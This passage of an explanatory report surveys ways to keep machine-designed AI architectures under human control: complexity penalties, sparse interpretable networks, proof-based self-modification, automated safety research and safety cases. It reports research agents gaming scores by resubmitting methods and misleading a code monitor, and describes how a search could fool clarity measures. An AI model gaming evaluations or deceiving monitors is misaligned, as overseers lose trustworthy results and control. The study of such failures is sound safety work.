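| Design A | 82.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Design B | 80.0 | 79.25 | 78.5 |
| Winner | A | A | B |

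The two designs tie at $k=2/25=0.08$. The value of $k$ is the amount of accuracy that developers would give up to remove one part, so an experiment can't determine the right value. A company in close competition has a reason to set it low. Setting it too high favors crude designs. For example, a design with two parts and 70% accuracy would beat both A and B at any $k$ above about 0.77. Developers can avoid fixing $k$ in advance by keeping every design that no other beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and letting a person choose among them.

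There is some evidence that penalising complexity would reduce performance only a little. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. The agents' methods became more complex over every run, and later methods also scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Much of the added complexity may have been useless, like the 70% of statements that software could delete from the programs in the search for Lion.

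The measure of complexity is the weak point, because a search can lower the measured complexity without making the design any clearer. If the measure is the number of parts, an agent can wrap ten operations in one function that counts as one part. Counting the bits in the specification would make this harder, but a short specification can still be hard to understand. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit took only 1,800 bits to specify, and he never fully explained it. A search can also move complexity out of the specification and into the weights, which hold nearly all of the content of the learning rule Disco57. If a language model rates the clarity of each design, as Claude Sonnet 5 rated complexity for Chen's group, the search may favour designs with reassuring code comments.

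A sounder measure would be whether people who have studied a design can predict how changes will affect it, for instance which component they can remove without harm. This is harder to fake, but it takes people's time and extra training runs, so developers could use it on only a few finalists.

### Networks that are easier to read once trained

Neither a restricted list nor a simplicity score makes the trained weights readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to make them readable by changing the training. In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly every neuron connects to every channel it could use, and one neuron may take part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to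 zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so each neuron ended up with only a few connections.

To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other part of the network at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the network was using it.

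The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections:

1. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

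A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then comparing the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this average must shrink as the text gets longer. If each opening bracket counted as 1 and the threshold were 0.15, two brackets in ten tokens would average 0.2 and be treated as nested, while one would average 0.1 and be treated as flat. But two brackets in 40 tokens would average only 0.05, so the model would wrongly treat the list as flat. The real model failed on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Control requires being able to predict errors before seeing them, and people could predict this one because they knew how the network worked.

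Gao and colleagues call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping fewer weights makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of surviving weights is both easier to read and better at predicting, but the group could not keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights. The Zhongguancun model, which is not especially large, has 7.39 billion weights. Explaining the circuits is also slow. The researchers explained three, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. At that rate, one person would need about 40 working years to explain 10,000 behaviours.

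Later work may reduce the labour of interpreting weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. An automated pipeline could then explain weights one at a time, although a single weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

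Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with translators between the two at every layer, so that people could study the sparse model as a readable substitute. The two models are therefore compared layer by layer, whereas the decision trees that Flint criticised only imitated a network's answers. The results are preliminary, but the approach could suit machine-made designs, because developers would keep the efficient network and examine it through the sparse one. The experiments so far used transformers, so someone would first have to show that the translation works for a memory like DeltaNet's.

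### Designing instead of searching

Chris Olah hoped that understanding trained networks would let people design new ones deliberately and rely less on search. The bracket circuit is a small example of how this might work. An engineer who knows that the network averages where it should count can give it a component that counts. A search guided only by scores can show that one design did worse than another, but it has to find the remedy by trial and error.

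Olah acknowledged that the hope has had little success in practice. When he asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all wanted it to suggest specific improvements to their models. He concluded that the field would advance much faster once it could do that, but would then also help people build more capable systems. This side effect is awkward for a safety measure, though it gives companies a commercial reason to fund interpretability research.

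Deliberate design and search may also merge. An agent in a research loop could examine the inside of each trained network before it proposes the next change. Its stated motivation would then refer to something people could check. But the agent would have to interpret the network correctly, which Claude did not always do in Ahmed's test.

### Proof before change

The strictest proposal is to allow a change only after it has been proved to be an improvement. *Gödel Machines*, a technical report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first issued in 2003, describes a program that follows this rule. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what people know about its environment. It also has a utility function, which gives a numerical measure of how well things go, such as the total reward the program can expect. A proof searcher looks for a proof that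 a particular rewrite of the code would raise the expected utility, and the program makes the change only if the searcher finds one.

The proof also has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, meaning that the program can't get stuck, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did, with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

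*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. This holds at most for rewrites whose value someone can prove. People adopt nearly all changes to neural networks because of test results, since nobody can write axioms that imply a new form of attention will predict text better.

For control, the choice of utility function matters more than the difficulty of finding proofs. A proof shows that a rewrite raises the function's value, so if the function omits something people care about, the program can sacrifice it in a rewrite that is proven useful. The safeguard is not permanent either. According to *2006* (2007), a short account of the idea, the program may destroy its proof searcher in a rewrite, as long as it has first proved that the rewrite is useful. A correct proof may also be far too long for a person to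 follow. A simple program could check every line, which would give people assurance about the successor but not an understanding of it.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem, which arises when an agent that relies on proofs wants to build a successor like itself. Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms. Whatever the successor does, it will first have proved in $T$ that the action is safe, and therefore the action will be safe. The last step requires the agent to trust the proofs of its own system, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. If $\Box_T P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", the theorem states that

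$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box_T P\rightarrow P)\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash P$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only for statements $P$ that it proves anyway. Let $P$ be "this action is safe". If the agent could prove this implication for every possible action, then $T$ would prove that every action is safe, even the dangerous ones. A reliable system can't do that, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so in a simple hierarchy of systems the sequence of successors eventually ends.

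Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. Also in 2013, Benja Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound formal systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent, so a line of successors need not end. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a "logical inductor", which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring certainty. Roughly speaking, it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable, but it needs far too much computing power for practical use. None of this work directly constrains today's developers, because their systems don't rely on proofs when they help build successors.

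Proof is more practical for narrow claims about a specification. An engineer could prove from the code that later tokens never influence earlier positions, or that a network has no hidden route from its upper layers to its lower ones. Such proofs would replace some of the checks that ASI-Arch makes by running examples, though they would not show what the network will learn.

### Letting AI do the checking

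If AI systems produce designs faster than people can examine them, other AI systems might do the examining. The work by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is a substantial test of whether agents can do research on safety. Their agents, which use Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each kind, the procedure was as follows:

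1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five researcher agents start work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper.
3. A monitor, also a language model, reads the code. It rejects the method if the code differs materially from the paper or uses the test data.
4. The method trains a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks and posts it where all five agents can see it.
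6. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

On each benchmark, a method is measured by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closes. The score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

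The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen's group selected for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always did better than no training when another program tried to provoke the misbehaviour in conversation.

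The group also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven problems the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. But each agent costs only about $4 an hour in model use, so running all five for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, and developers can afford many attempts.

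An agent has to finish its paper before training starts, and the software then locks the text, so the agent can't invent a rationale to fit the result. This partly solves a problem with the motivations in ASI-Arch. People can still be confident only about what the agent tried, and they need the same ablations as before to find out whether the method works for the stated reason.

Monitoring caught agents trying to cheat 39 times among 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the group reported came from a caught attempt, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the number of attempts the monitor missed is unknown.

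In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet could change only the training data, which limited its search to something people can inspect. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The 65% was measured with the same kind of audit that Sonnet was trying to improve results on, so some of the gain may be overfitting. Still, the trial shows a weaker system helping to correct a stronger one on problems that people had already defined.

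The main limitation is that the agents had benchmarks to improve on. There is no benchmark for an unknown kind of misbehaviour, and misbehaviour that appears only after days of independent work is slow to test for. Chen and colleagues expect that safety research could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. The agents also worked on how models behave and did not try to explain an unfamiliar architecture, a task for which nobody has an equally clear score.

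Conitzer's objection is more basic. He thinks AI can help with alignment research but calls full automation "a contradiction in terms", because creating the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people do. Everything would then depend on whether that system was aligned with human interests when people stopped being involved. He doubts people can do this last work well when they can't even agree on what might happen afterwards. He grants that automated alignment research would be better than nothing if companies went ahead anyway, but compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football.

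In the Anthropic experiments, people chose the problems and validated the benchmarks, so the objection does not apply to them yet. But Chen and colleagues propose automating some of this work, with one system that predicts new kinds of misbehaviour and another that turns a few examples into a test. Both would be useful, but people would then do less of the work that Conitzer thinks they can't hand over.

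### Conditions for going ahead

Developers could also agree not to continue until they have met certain conditions. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series. They called for a ban on AI systems copying themselves, improving themselves, or creating new systems that are at least as capable, unless humans explicitly approve and help.

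Taken literally, the rule applies widely. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, and Karpathy's autoresearch changes a language model's training code overnight. People approved both projects, but not each step. The rule also sets no standard for how much an approver must understand. Comprehension audits are meant to fill that gap.

People also find it hard to agree on what to require before they approve. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. One person left because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better computer security to a deep understanding of how to align advanced systems. Conitzer attributes this range to the different futures people had in mind. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's AI, and others pictured a system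 whose thinking people could not follow at all.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and it would give the person who approves the system something to judge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and notes that each case covers use in a particular context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

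According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's proposed principles would have several senior managers review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. Knowing which systems a faulty model had influenced could help people repair its successors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) adds that developers should store records of what agents do in a form that no one can alter.

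In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the plan would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but was not sure it would be enough. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

The proposal's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, which leaves a gap for machine-designed architectures. Developers choose an architecture earlier, and may have spent months training it to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. If a safety case failed that late, acting on the failure would be expensive. Reviewing the architecture before the first large training run would cost much less, and the wiring checks described above need only the code.

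Anthropic has chosen to limit speed instead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait up to four. The limit would have little effect while each generation takes months to build, but a large one if that time fell to days. Two weeks is enough to repeat a set of behavioural tests, but Young's tool for reading Mamba-2's memory came roughly two years after Mamba-2's release. Developers with a deadline might work faster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that safety research is exempt from the wait and that Anthropic itself decides what counts.

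On the day Anthropic announced its waiting period, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Before passing each capability threshold, measured mainly by perplexity, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the main criterion to be whether people can monitor the model. An architecture that reasoned without producing readable text would struggle to meet that criterion, however well it scored in a search. The criterion would also give people running research loops a reason to keep designs that reason in readable text, provided that the companies agreed on a test that a design couldn't pass just by producing plausible text.
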